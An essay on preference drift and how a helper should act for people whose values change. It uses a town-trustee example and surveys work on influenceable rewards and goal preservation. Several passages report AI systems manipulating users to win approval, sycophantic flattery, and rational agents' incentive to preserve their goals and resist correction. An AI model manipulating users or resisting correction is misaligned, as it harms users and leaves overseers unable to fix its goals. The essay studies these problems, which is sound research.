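When someone's preference changes because they have learned or thought more, a helper can aim at what that person would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution but argue that it fails for drift, because drifted preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones.

For drift, this follows almost from the definition. Suppose the founder wanted houses of two storeys and the successors of year forty want six. They know things she did not, such as how much land a tall house saves. If the trustee could tell her all of it, she might accept three storeys. The remaining difference of three storeys would then be due to drift. More information would not remove it, because both sides would already have the same information. The founder's old preference is also no better informed than the new one, so information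 gives no reason to favour it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the same about deliberate changes and transformative experiences, but the claim is more doubtful there. Someone who practises an art for years, or becomes a parent, learns something about what she has come to value.

Keswani and colleagues found that choices seldom reveal why a preference changed, so the trustee will rarely be certain that the last three storeys are drift. Any rule he adopts for drift will therefore also apply to some changes made for good reasons that nobody told him about.

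### Drift as loss

The case against drift is simplest if the founder judges it by what she wants now. In *Value Deathism*, Vladimir Nesov argues that if future agents have different values, they will not shape the future according to ours, and it will be much worse than it could have been. People tend to excuse a gradual change of values as normal when they would notice a sudden one, but he thinks only the result matters.

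Nesov was replying to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expected human values to keep changing as they always have, and to Robin Hanson, who thought it acceptable, if not ideal, for descendants' values to differ from ours. Nesov compares this attitude to making peace with death. People who believe death is unavoidable persuade themselves that it is good, although being unavoidable does not make something good.

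One critic replied that they are not separate. Someone whose deepest wish is to square the circle should stop wanting to when she learns that it is impossible. But the impossibility of a goal is a clearer reason to stop pursuing it than to stop caring about it. Drift is also a matter of degree, so a founder who cannot prevent it may still be able to slow it.

Another objection is that the founder will be dead by year one hundred and so has no stake in it. A defender of Nesov responds by imagining an offer of $1,000 a year for life, on condition that your family is tortured a minute after you die. Almost everyone would refuse, because people care about what happens after their death.

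The argument is strongest for agents whose later values will control a lot. An ordinary townsman who slowly stops caring about the river does it little harm, but the successors decide what the trustee builds.

### How much the founder would lose

The four-attribute town gives a way to measure the loss, if its attributes can now fall below zero. The founder gives trade, housing, the river and neighbourliness equal weight, and the best town is worth 20 to her. Any set of four weights can be drawn as an arrow in a space of four dimensions. If the trustee builds the best town by the successors' weights, its value to the founder is

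20 × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between her arrow and theirs. If they still want exactly what she wanted, θ is zero and she gets the full 20. If they come to prefer a dirty river, their weight for it is negative, and the trustee will pollute it on purpose.

Suppose the successors' arrow turns a little each year, with every sideways direction equally likely, and the cosine of the turn averages 0.99 (a turn of about 8 degrees). The sideways movements cancel out on average, so the expected agreement with the founder is multiplied by 0.99 each year. After t years, the founder's expected share of the best value is 0.99ᵗ.

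| Years | Share of the best value, with drift | Value to the founder, with drift | Share of the best value, with noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 18.1 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 7.3 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 2.7 | 0.99 |

The last column covers successors who keep the founder's preferences but misreport them slightly each year. Each year's error starts from the same arrow, so the errors do not accumulate.

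The figure of 0.99 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. The Dutch survey of values implied a year-to-year correlation of about 0.98, but that correlation reflects people's positions relative to one another, and it includes changes people made for good reasons.

Drift that keeps going the same way, like the taste for height, moves the successors away from the founder's values much faster. At 8 degrees a year, their arrow would be at right angles to hers after about 11 years, and their ideal town would be worth nothing to her. A pull towards older values limits the loss. If the successors have a 1 in 50 chance each year of returning to the founder's outlook before the next turn, her expected share never falls below about 0.66.

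A floor at zero also limits the damage. If the successors could neglect the river but not make it worse than zero, and still cared about at least one of the four attributes, the town would always be worth at least 10 to her.

The model also leaves out progress. Suppose the successors become better at producing whatever they want, so that every attribute can be 1% higher each year. After a century, the town's expected value to the founder is about 19.8, nearly what the best town was worth at the start. Without drift, it would have been worth 54. The founder might see no decline, which is why Nesov compares the future with what it could have been rather than with the present.

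Finally, the model measures a town's value by the founder's weights. By the successors' own weights, their town is always worth the full 20, and after a century the founder's ideal town is worth, on average, only 0.37 of that.

### Drift as ordinary life

The successors could reply that the founder's values also came from drift. Her ancestors' tastes changed over centuries before she inherited them, and she doesn't think the result ruined what they wanted. One of Nesov's readers made the same point using puberty, which gives people a new interest in sex that they didn't choose but that few adults would want removed.

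This argument treats much learning as drift. Another reader observed that earlier generations condemned lending at interest, but would probably have changed their minds if they had seen how useful loans are in a modern economy. The founder can welcome changes that come from learning and still object to the rest. Her satisfaction with past drift is also weak evidence that drift is good, because she judges it by the preferences it gave her, and the successors will be equally satisfied with wherever they end up.

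One essayist who favours letting values drift holds that values are habits of judging some actions to be good, not things people possess. Circumstances form these habits, so he thinks the habits should be free to change when circumstances do. He attributes the wish to prevent drift to attachment to the present and fear of impermanence. He says we should let people drift away from their commitment to charity, just as we would not want racists to arrange incentives that kept them racist in the face of evidence.

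The essay's sharpest critic replied that every value has a cause, so if having a cause showed that a value was not worth keeping, no value would be worth keeping. The critic also thought the essay assumed, without saying so, that people should not protect a value they might easily have lacked. The winner of a race does not worry about the races someone else would have won. The author answered that he had meant no such judgement, only that minds adapt to their conditions or perish. But a value can help people survive without being worth having. A town under a tyrant, for example, may adapt by ceasing to care about freedom. His example of the racists also depends on evidence, so it is a better argument for being open to learning than for being open to drift.

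Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a more modest defence. They think a good AI assistant lets a person's values grow and change in acceptable ways, possibly including drift, without manipulating or restricting them. An assistant can do this without endorsing drift, much as a doctor can respect a patient's changing tastes without having a view on them.

Future drift may be harmful even if past drift was not. In an online discussion about how to define AI alignment, one researcher outlined a possible argument for worrying. Human values may be robust to the environmental changes that occur in nature but not to new kinds of change, in which case the drift within a single generation might halve the value of the future. He thought it plausible, perhaps 50% likely, that AI would speed up such changes far more than it sped up people's understanding of how to prevent them. In the model of the town, losing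 half over a thirty-year generation means keeping about 97.7% each year, which leaves about a tenth after a century.

He stressed that the argument depends on several uncertain steps all being correct, and he thought work on the problem was about a tenth as valuable as work on making AI systems try to do what people want. The researcher he was answering disagreed, and considered the danger that well-meaning AI would corrupt human values comparable to the danger from badly motivated AI. He put both above 20% if superhuman AI came soon. Neither had data on how fast values drift, so these numbers are only their personal judgements.

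### Old and new preferences as equals

If neither information nor ancestry favours one set of preferences, perhaps the two have equal standing. A reply to the forum post *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* points out that a change can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. The figures for the town are also symmetric, since each side rates the other's ideal town at 0.37 of the best value. Calling the change a loss without saying by whose standard treats the founder's viewpoint as a fact about the town.

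Though the founder and her successors have equal standing, they are not indifferent between the two towns, since each side prefers its own. Neutrality suits an observer who cares about neither town, but the trustee is supposed to be acting for someone. Counting both sides equally also doesn't tell him how many storeys to build.

The symmetry disappears if there is a correct standard that perhaps neither side knows. One researcher in the alignment discussion compared values to mathematics, where people want true beliefs and would not be content to hear that their beliefs had merely evolved. Suppose the founder's values were imperfect, and her ideal town had 0.8 of the best value by the correct standard. The calculation for random turns works for any standard fixed in advance, so the expected figure after a century of drift is 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.29. Undirected drift therefore loses value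 on average if the founder's initial values were better than chance. If they were worse than chance, drift would help, because on average it would carry the town away from them.

That is a better argument against neutrality than the founder's loyalty to her own tastes. But if there is no correct height for houses, it gives no reason against neutrality about their height.

### Letting present values set the limit

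The founder may care about how her successors' preferences change, as well as what they choose. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that research on AI's influence should take account of people's preferences about how preferences change. It distinguishes permissible changes from other changes and from outright manipulation. On this view, the founder's present values determine how much drift is acceptable.

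People do seem to have such preferences. One commentator said that a person who still had the values they held at age six would seem mentally ill, and that someone who changed ideology every day would seem little better. Another accepted that drift is bad, strictly speaking, but wanted decisions about the future to be made by people who had seen it. A third thought it would be a strange coincidence if human values, which are haphazard, ranked exactly zero drift above every other amount. A sceptic replied that people care about a limited number of things, and drift need not be one of them.

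Suppose the founder gives 5 points to the living shaping their own town, whatever they build. The trustee could impose her ideal town, worth 20 points to her, or follow the successors, worth 20 × 0.99ᵗ + 5 on average after t years. Following them is better for about 28 years. If she gave self-government 15 points, following them would be better for about 138 years. She could also set different limits for different matters, letting taste in houses drift freely but allowing no drift in the wish for clean water.

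The total loss depends on who may permit it. If each generation allows the next to lose a tenth of the best value by its own standard, the founder can expect to keep only about a third after ten generations. To limit the total, the trustee has to keep measuring from the founder's original preferences. The successors may reasonably ask why preferences that nobody now holds should be the standard.

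The position also works badly for people who have never thought about the matter. Many shrug when they hear that their values at eighty will differ from their values at eighteen. Some of them expect only their circumstances to change, so that having a family and savings will affect how they vote but not what they ultimately want. People who shrug for this reason have not permitted a change in their ultimate values. And if values can be true or false, permitting a change to false values does not make it harmless.

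Despite these problems, this position is the most useful for someone writing a specification, because it lets the founder object to drift in the cases where she minds it without committing her to object in every case.

### What people call drift

People often use the word "drift" for changes of values they disapprove of. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have argued about this. One complained that the community used "value drift" almost entirely for people becoming less committed to effective altruism, and never for someone becoming more altruistic, though that is also a change of values. Some of the supposed drift was not a change of values, as when a person stopped donating because she had taken a pay cut to work for a charity.

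Several people who replied preferred plainer wording, such as "drop-out rate" or "value shift". One thought effective altruists had borrowed an alarming term from AI alignment for what most people would call changing priorities. Another partly defended the usage, because a writer can judge a change by her own moral view without claiming that everyone shares it. The critic worried that calling reflective change "drift" would make people reluctant to reflect.

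The founder can test her stated weights by imagining the reverse change. When her successors gave neighbourliness no weight, their town was worth 17.3 to her, and she would call that decline. If they gave it double weight, their town would be worth 18.9, also less than 20, but she might well call that progress. If she would, her stated weights do not fully describe what she wants.

### Large changes that nobody decided on

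A person can have a reason for every step and none for the change as a whole. In *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes decisions that transform someone's beliefs and values and cannot be undone. A person opts when she knows that she has a real choice and that it will change who she is. Afterwards, she measures her life against the option she rejected. A convert knows that her life is changing but feels that she has no choice. A person who drifts does not recognise that what she is doing will transform her.

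Suppose a successor takes a season's work in the capital because the pay is good. She returns the next year because she now has friends there, and later buys a house to save on rent. After fifteen years she has no interest in the river. She never decided to give it up, whereas an opter would at least have compared the two lives.

Comparing them might not have settled the matter. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) reports two reasons Ullmann-Margalit gave for why such a choice resists rational assessment. First, the person has a different personality before and after the choice, and it is unclear whether the earlier or the later personality's values should justify it. Second, reasons always belong to some framework of values, so nobody can use them to choose the framework.

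Ben-Menahem rejects the second argument because a person's values are more like scientific theories, which people revise when the consequences turn out badly, than like a deductive system with fixed axioms. This suggests a way drifted preferences could gain some authority. The taste for towers may have arisen for no reason, but after living in towers for twenty years, the successors know whether old people are stranded upstairs and whether neighbours still meet. If they keep the taste after that experience, it is better informed than when it arose. Ben-Menahem concedes that judging a consequence to be bad already involves values. The check therefore works best for consequences that both the founder and the successors would mind.

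### Gradual, reversible or approved

Gradual drift is better for the founder than a sudden change to the same preferences, because she gets more of what she wanted in the meantime. In the model, her average share over the first century is 0.63, compared with 0.37 if the whole change comes in the first year. The towns at the end are equally bad by her standard in both cases. A slow change also gives people time to notice it and object, but each step may be too small for anyone to bother objecting, as it was for the successor who moved to the capital.

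Reversibility limits the harm only if somebody later wants to go back. A polluted river may recover in ten years, but successors who like it polluted won't start the recovery. Random drift seldom restores old preferences. After a very long period of drift in the four-attribute town, the founder would have only about a 2% chance in any given year of getting more than 0.9 of the best value, and with a hundred attributes the chance would be negligible. Ullmann-Margalit doubts that a transformed person can undo the change in any real sense, because that person can wish to be her earlier self without being able to become it. A change that can be undone still does less harm than one that can't, whatever authority the new preferences have.

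Later approval tests drift no better than it tests other changes. In a note to her later essay *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they became parents. He had a child, became boring just as he had feared, and was happy. She asks who is entitled to say whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf.

His approval of being boring is weak evidence, because his earlier self would have expected that approval and been appalled by it. His happiness is better evidence, because even before the child was born he presumably wanted to be happy. The trustee can look for similar evidence in the town. If the successors merely say that they like towers, he learns only that their taste has changed. If they also have cleaner water and know more of their neighbours than people did in year one, the founder would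 have some reason of her own to be glad.

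## Acting for someone whose preferences have changed

When the trustee cannot dismiss either the old preferences or the new ones, he needs a rule for acting on both. The founder may also need one during her own lifetime. Suppose she is middle-aged and has one empty plot left beside the square, where she could build a theatre or a walled garden. She has loved the theatre since she was young, but her older friends have tired of crowds and she expects that she will too. She rates the options on one scale for three "selves", which are herself at three periods of her life.

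| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Garden | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Empty plot | 4 | 4 | 4 |

She builds the theatre if she serves her earliest or present self, and plants the garden if she serves her latest self. If she does only what every self prefers to the empty plot, she does nothing, because her latest self prefers the empty plot to the theatre and her earliest self prefers the empty plot to the garden.

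All four rules give bad results in other cases. Pettigrew (2018), in the manuscript of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would enjoy the rides today but probably not at ninety, so serving his present self would waste the money. Serving the earliest self would make a classics graduate become a train driver because he wanted to be one as a small boy. Serving the latest self can sacrifice preferences a person holds for decades to those they hold only in their last few years. Requiring all the selves to agree lets one self block a large benefit to the others to avoid a trivial loss.

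### A weighted sum

Pettigrew proposes a compromise. He treats a person as a group made up of her selves and gives each option a the value

V(a) = sum over states s of P(s) × [sum over selves i of αᵢ × Uᵢ(a, s)].

P(s) is the present self's probability for state s if she chooses a, Uᵢ is the utility function of self i, and αᵢ is the weight given to self i. The weights add up to 1, and in the full theory the weights can differ between states.

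Only the present self's probabilities count, because she should already have taken account of whatever her past selves knew. But her past selves' utilities count as well as her own. Similarly, members of a group can't reasonably object if their leader acts on the best available estimate of the facts, but they can if he considers only his own wishes.

The founder is certain of the outcomes, so she only needs to compare weighted averages. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for her past, present and future selves, the theatre scores 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 and the garden scores 5.8. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the garden scores 6.2 and the theatre 5.6. If her past self's weight stays at 0.2, the garden scores higher once her future self's weight exceeds 0.34.

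Adding the scores also requires a common scale for the preferences of all her selves, and some philosophers doubt that one exists. If she had scored her future self's preferences on a scale half as large, the theatre would score higher even with the second set of weights, by 5.2 to 4.4.

The result can also depend on how finely the founder describes the outcomes, as Pettigrew shows. He proposes describing them in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves ever cares about. But she cannot include things she has not yet conceived of, even if her future self will care about them.

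### Choosing the weights

Pettigrew finds few rules that every rational person must follow in setting the weights. Instead, he offers considerations, all based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that people have reason to care more about the selves they are more closely connected to. Selves can be connected by shared memories and beliefs, by shared values, or by one self's sacrifices for another.

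Pettigrew gives weight to past selves mainly because of the sacrifices they made. Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the example of Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music. She gave up time with friends to practise, and worked hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics at a university that accepted her because of that schoolwork. He thinks it reasonable for her to give some weight to the selves whose efforts she is benefiting from, and he argues that such benefits can even create an obligation.

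Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind by arguing that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that Nozick's own theory of property also imposes duties without consent, since everyone must keep off land that somebody else has claimed.

Giving equal weight to a person's selves at different times can favor adapting to a bad situation over reforming it. Suppose a harsh council governs the town, and a successor rates life under it at 2. If she campaigns for reform, all her selves will rate the result at 5. If she instead learns to love the council, her future self will rate life under it at 12, while her other two selves still rate it at 2. With equal weights, adapting scores (2 + 2 + 12) / 3 = 5.3, which is higher than the 5 for reform. Pettigrew calls this conclusion intolerable. One remedy is to give no weight to a self whose values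 are impermissible, and another is to give more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present self's.

He applies the second remedy to Aneri, who is choosing between police work and conservation. She knows that police training tends to make recruits value conformity more. In his figures, she rates conservation at 6 throughout her life, and police work at 2 now but 18 after the training changes her. She should join the police only if she gives her future self a weight of more than a quarter.

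Weighting new preferences by their closeness to the person's old values limits the reward for adapting, but closeness is a poor guide to whether a change was legitimate. The bookkeeper who took up nursing may have moved further from her old values than the clerk with his cooking videos, in which case her new preferences would count for less than his. The trustee would therefore have to judge how a preference arose before weighting it.

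The weights can also change over time. Suppose the founder always gives her present self a weight of 0.5, and she builds the theatre now. When she is old, her ratings of 2 for the theatre and 9 for the garden get that weight. If her younger self's ratings get 0.2 and her middle-aged self's get 0.3, the garden beats the theatre by 6.6 to 5.0. She would then pay to demolish the theatre, having already paid to build it. Fixed weights would prevent this, but Pettigrew denies that such reversals are irrational.

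### Judging a life by the person who leads it

In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers a harder case, in which every choice leads to regret. Someone knows that if she marries she will prefer being unmarried, and that if she stays unmarried she will prefer being married. Bykvist argues that the prudent choice depends on how she would feel about each life while leading it, and that how she would feel about the life she didn't lead is irrelevant.

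Some invented numbers show how this works.

| | Her rating of being married | Her rating of being unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 4 | 7 |
| If she stays unmarried | 8 | 3 |

On Bykvist's view, she should marry, because she would rate her married life 4 if she married and her unmarried life 3 if she stayed unmarried. The 7 and the 8 don't count, because they are ratings of lives she would not be leading.

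The comparison has the odd consequence that, once married, she has the life with the higher rating but prefers the other one. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that anyone risks incoherence who holds both that a person's preferences determine which life is better for her and that her desires determine how good each life is for her.

His view suits a person choosing between her own possible lives, and it needs no weights. But it fully counts the contentment of the successor who learned to love the harsh council. It is also of little help with a founder who has died, since she will not live any of the lives the trustee affects.

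### When an earlier self may bind a later one

Parfit's best-known case is about whether a person can protect his values from his own later change of mind. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman is a socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document, which only his wife can cancel, giving the land to the peasants when he inherits. He expects to lose his ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel the document.

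Parfit thinks she should refuse. Someone who has been made a promise can normally release the other person from it. But Parfit holds that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, no longer the person she made the promise to, so he can't release her from it any more than a stranger could.

The same reasoning weakens other commitments. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argues that a person is less bound by an earlier self's promises when he has little connection to that self. The nobleman's wife may still owe it to his younger self to refuse, but the older man has less reason to feel bound by the younger man's vows. It is also unclear what entitled the young man to give away land that would belong to someone with so little connection to him. The peasants' need for the land may be a better reason for her to refuse than her promise.

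In a Ulysses contract, someone asks others to override a wish she expects to have later. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. People with recurrent mental illness sometimes similarly ask doctors to treat them in the next episode even if they refuse. The case for binding is strong here because the later wish will pass, and the person is likely to be glad afterwards that nobody gave in to it. The nobleman's change of heart is permanent, so he will not later be glad if his wife holds him to his earlier wish.

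It can be hard to tell a passing wish from a real change. Pettigrew describes two dying people who ask for a priest. Bill has been an atheist all his life and took pride in facing death without religion, but now he is terrified. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is interfering with how he acts on them. Brenda was also an atheist until she visited the Vatican, where she returned day after day to Michelangelo's *Pietà* and found God. A car accident on the way home left her dying. If each of them had once made a friend promise to keep priests away, Bill's friend would have some reason to keep the promise, but Brenda's friend should call the priest.

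In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) says the future self has a right to an "open present". The present self must not destroy what anyone would need to pursue their own principles, such as health, education and basic rights. A teenage athlete can devote herself to sport, but she should also get enough schooling to do something else. A later self whose core principles have changed is free to abandon the earlier self's plans, and Viganò thinks it would be inauthentic of her to carry on with them.

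The founder can respect both the reason for binding and this limit by requiring a delay. Suppose she lets her successors sell the meadow only if they vote for it twice, two years apart. The second vote will probably prevent a sale prompted by panic in a year of bad harvests, but it will still allow one that reflects a lasting change of mind. If the change is a good one, the successors have to wait two years to act on it. The delay doesn't protect against drift, because successors who have drifted will vote the same way both times.

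### When the helper can change what people want

In the cases so far, the helper had no part in changing the preferences, but the trustee's newsletter shows that a helper can influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* opens with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and order some unhealthy food. If training has rewarded the assistant for her eventual satisfaction, its best strategy may be to soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly and is content.

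Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step to collect reward from a fixed reward function. Theirs has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, each with its own reward function;
- A, the actions open to the agent;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to θ′ after action a;
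- R_θ(s, a, s′), how the person rates that step when in cognitive state θ.

The model is "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. A policy influences the person if her reward functions develop differently under it than they would have if the agent had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

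In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them once makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook.

| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If each step is scored by how Bob rates it at the time, doing nothing for three steps totals 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, and showing him theories at every step totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An agent that maximises this sum will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start. Over two steps it would do nothing, because showing him theories totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20.

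Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column gives the result for Bob over three steps, starting from his original outlook.

| Objective | Preferences that rate each step | Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Converted | Rewards making him easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Converted | Gives no weight to earlier objections |
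| Initial reward | Those he had at the start | Left alone | Can lock in his first outlook |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Left alone | Gives no credit for helping him improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the system may not alter their natural course | Left alone | Often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Misses later costs |
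| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the set | Somebody must choose correctly |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD lets the system act only if the result scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could have. This is the same unanimity rule that kept the founder's plot empty. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that cannot be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. Under Bob's original outlook, inaction scores 30 and nothing else scores as high, so the system can only leave him alone.

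An agent that serves someone's initial preferences can still influence that person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he hates it. An agent serving his initial preferences will urge him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he then rates every step at −10. Looking only one step ahead can also fail. A recommender that considers only the next click will offer clickbait, because the user loses trust later. Planning further ahead would reveal that loss, but it would also give the system time to benefit from changing the user's preferences.

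Taking a weighted sum of Bob's original and altered outlooks does not solve the problem. Over all three steps, conversion scores −300 by his original outlook and 300 by his altered one, so it beats inaction once the altered outlook has a weight above 0.55. Weighting his three successive selves equally would give the altered outlook two thirds of the weight, because two of the three would be conspiracy theorists. Bykvist's view has a similar weakness when a helper can produce people who are happy with the lives it gives them.

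No formula that uses only these numbers can be right every time. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired on the sofa and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges. Her ratings are identical to Bob's, yet many people who would protect Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana. To treat the two differently, somebody has to judge that Diana's change is legitimate and Bob's is a corruption.

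Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the objectives that convert Bob. Training recommender systems on clicks is close to optimizing real-time reward. Training language models on people's judgments resembles optimizing final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Governments face the same difficulty when they "nudge" citizens towards a choice and ask whether those citizens approve. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses nudges that people approve of afterwards only because the nudge led to a change in their values.

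The model is limited because it treats the reward functions as known, although learning them would be hard, and counts a change of mood or belief as a change of reward. It also requires a baseline of inaction, which is hard to define for a service that people already use every day.

### Learning what someone wants without steering the answer

An agent that is still learning its goal may also be able to cheat by affecting what it learns. Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues define two conditions to guard against this in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020). A learning process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter.

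Suppose the trustee must find out whether the successors want timber or brick houses, then build what they want. Left alone, they want timber, and a timber town would score 6. If he ran a campaign that makes them want brick, he could still afford a brick town that would score 9. A trustee who maximises the final score will therefore run the campaign. His town would score 9 by a taste for brick and 1 by a taste for timber. If he built in brick without paying for a campaign, the town would score 10 by a taste for brick and 2 by a taste for timber. He chooses a plan that is worse than this by both standards because the campaign changes which standard is used for the final score. Armstrong and colleagues prove that riggable learning can lead an agent to such choices.

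An unriggable process can still be open to influence. Suppose the land has a 50% chance of containing clay. The successors want a timber town if there is clay and a brick town if there isn't. A timber town scores 6 either way, while a brick town scores 10 with clay and 2 without. Before he surveys the land, the trustee can reverse the successors' preference, whichever it is.

| | With clay | Without clay | Average score |
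|---|---|---|---|
| He leaves their taste alone | Timber, 6 | Brick, 2 | 4 |
| He reverses it | Brick, 10 | Timber, 6 | 8 |

Brick and timber are equally likely whether or not he interferes, so the process is unriggable, but he still gains by interfering. Making the process uninfluenceable removes this incentive. For example, he could be required to build whatever the successors would have chosen on the day he took office. Nothing he does later can change what they would have chosen then, so he gains only by estimating it accurately. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and that the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

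The drawback is that somebody must decide in advance which facts settle what people want. If the standard is what the successors want on the trustee's first day, they cannot revise it, even after living in timber houses for ten years and seeing them burn. If the standard is what they would want after learning more, the trustee needs a theory of which learning counts. Under these conditions, the trustee also gets no credit for helping to bring about a legitimate change, as a teacher does. The conditions work better for questions that already have an answer than for questions on which people are still forming a view.

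### What recent work has added

Recent experiments have tested whether training produces the behaviour these models predict. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users to win it. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. Further safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is better evidence of what such training rewards than of how often real people's preferences would change.

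A commercial system has shown a milder version of the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users, and said the company had relied too heavily on their short-term feedback. In 2026, Kanwal and Tran proposed five conditions intended to limit a system's influence on what people want.

The trustee's supervisors could make a similar mistake if they measured his work by the town's average satisfaction. If he had won over only the few successors who read every issue of the newsletter, the average would barely move. They would have to compare how he treated those readers with how he treated everyone else.

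## Keeping values stable without making them unrevisable

Rules for acting on changed preferences work only if the trustee keeps following them. His own aims can also shift, and the town may then go wrong even though the founder and her successors want the same things as before. The founder therefore needs a trustee whose values are stable but who accepts correction when she finds a mistake in her instructions.

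### Why a rational agent would keep its goals

There is an argument that AI systems will keep their values stable by default. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. One of these is to preserve their goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, summarise the argument that a rational agent should never turn itself into one with different goals, because it is more likely to reach its current goal if its future versions still pursue it.

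Suppose the trustee gives equal weight to trade, housing, the river and neighbourliness, as the founder does. Somebody offers him a course of study that would end his interest in neighbourliness. By his present weights, he will build a town worth 20 if he declines and one worth 17.3 if he accepts. He declines, although he knows that if he accepted, he would later think the second town the best possible.

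Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined this reasoning formally. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and also the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow at the next step. They proved that if the agent starts as a perfect maximiser of expected utility, its later policies do as well by its original utility function as the first one would have done. The theorem needs several assumptions:

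- The agent predicts how changing itself will affect what it does later.
- It judges every possible future by the utility function it has now.
- It always picks the best action and knows its environment accurately.
- Its utility function and beliefs ignore self-modification as such, and modifying itself has no direct effect on the world.

The first two assumptions matter a great deal. Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. Such an agent does best by adopting a function that gives everything the highest score. The same flaw led a system maximising real-time reward to convert Bob to conspiracy theories. An agent that ignores how self-modification affects its later actions is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may or may not do so. The last assumption excludes bargains, such as the one in which two rival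 successors both gained by softening their preferences.

The theorem applies whether or not the goals are good. If the founder's list left out the river, a perfectly rational trustee would preserve the omission. He would also have a reason to resist when she tried to correct it, because the amended list would lead to a town that scores lower on the current list. Regularly updating the list depends on his not acting on that reason.

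### When the agent makes small mistakes

No real trustee chooses perfectly, so Tětek and colleagues kept the model but allowed small errors. Their agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so a unit of utility at step t counts for γ^(t − 1) at step 1. With γ = 0.99, its total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

An agent makes a choice error of at most ε if its choices bring a discounted total no more than ε below the best available. An agent that cannot modify itself stays within ε at every step. If it can modify itself, the value it loses from step t onwards, as seen from step t, can be as much as

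min(ε / γ^(t − 1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

An agent can also choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function. If it misjudges the utility of each step by at most ε, its loss is never more than 2ε / (1 − γ). The table gives both limits for ε = 0.01.

| Step | Largest loss from a choice error of 0.01 | Largest loss from a utility error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 101 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 301 | 0.20 | 2 |
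| 461 | 1.02 | 2 |
| 701 | 11.4 | 2 |
| 918 and later | 100 | 2 |

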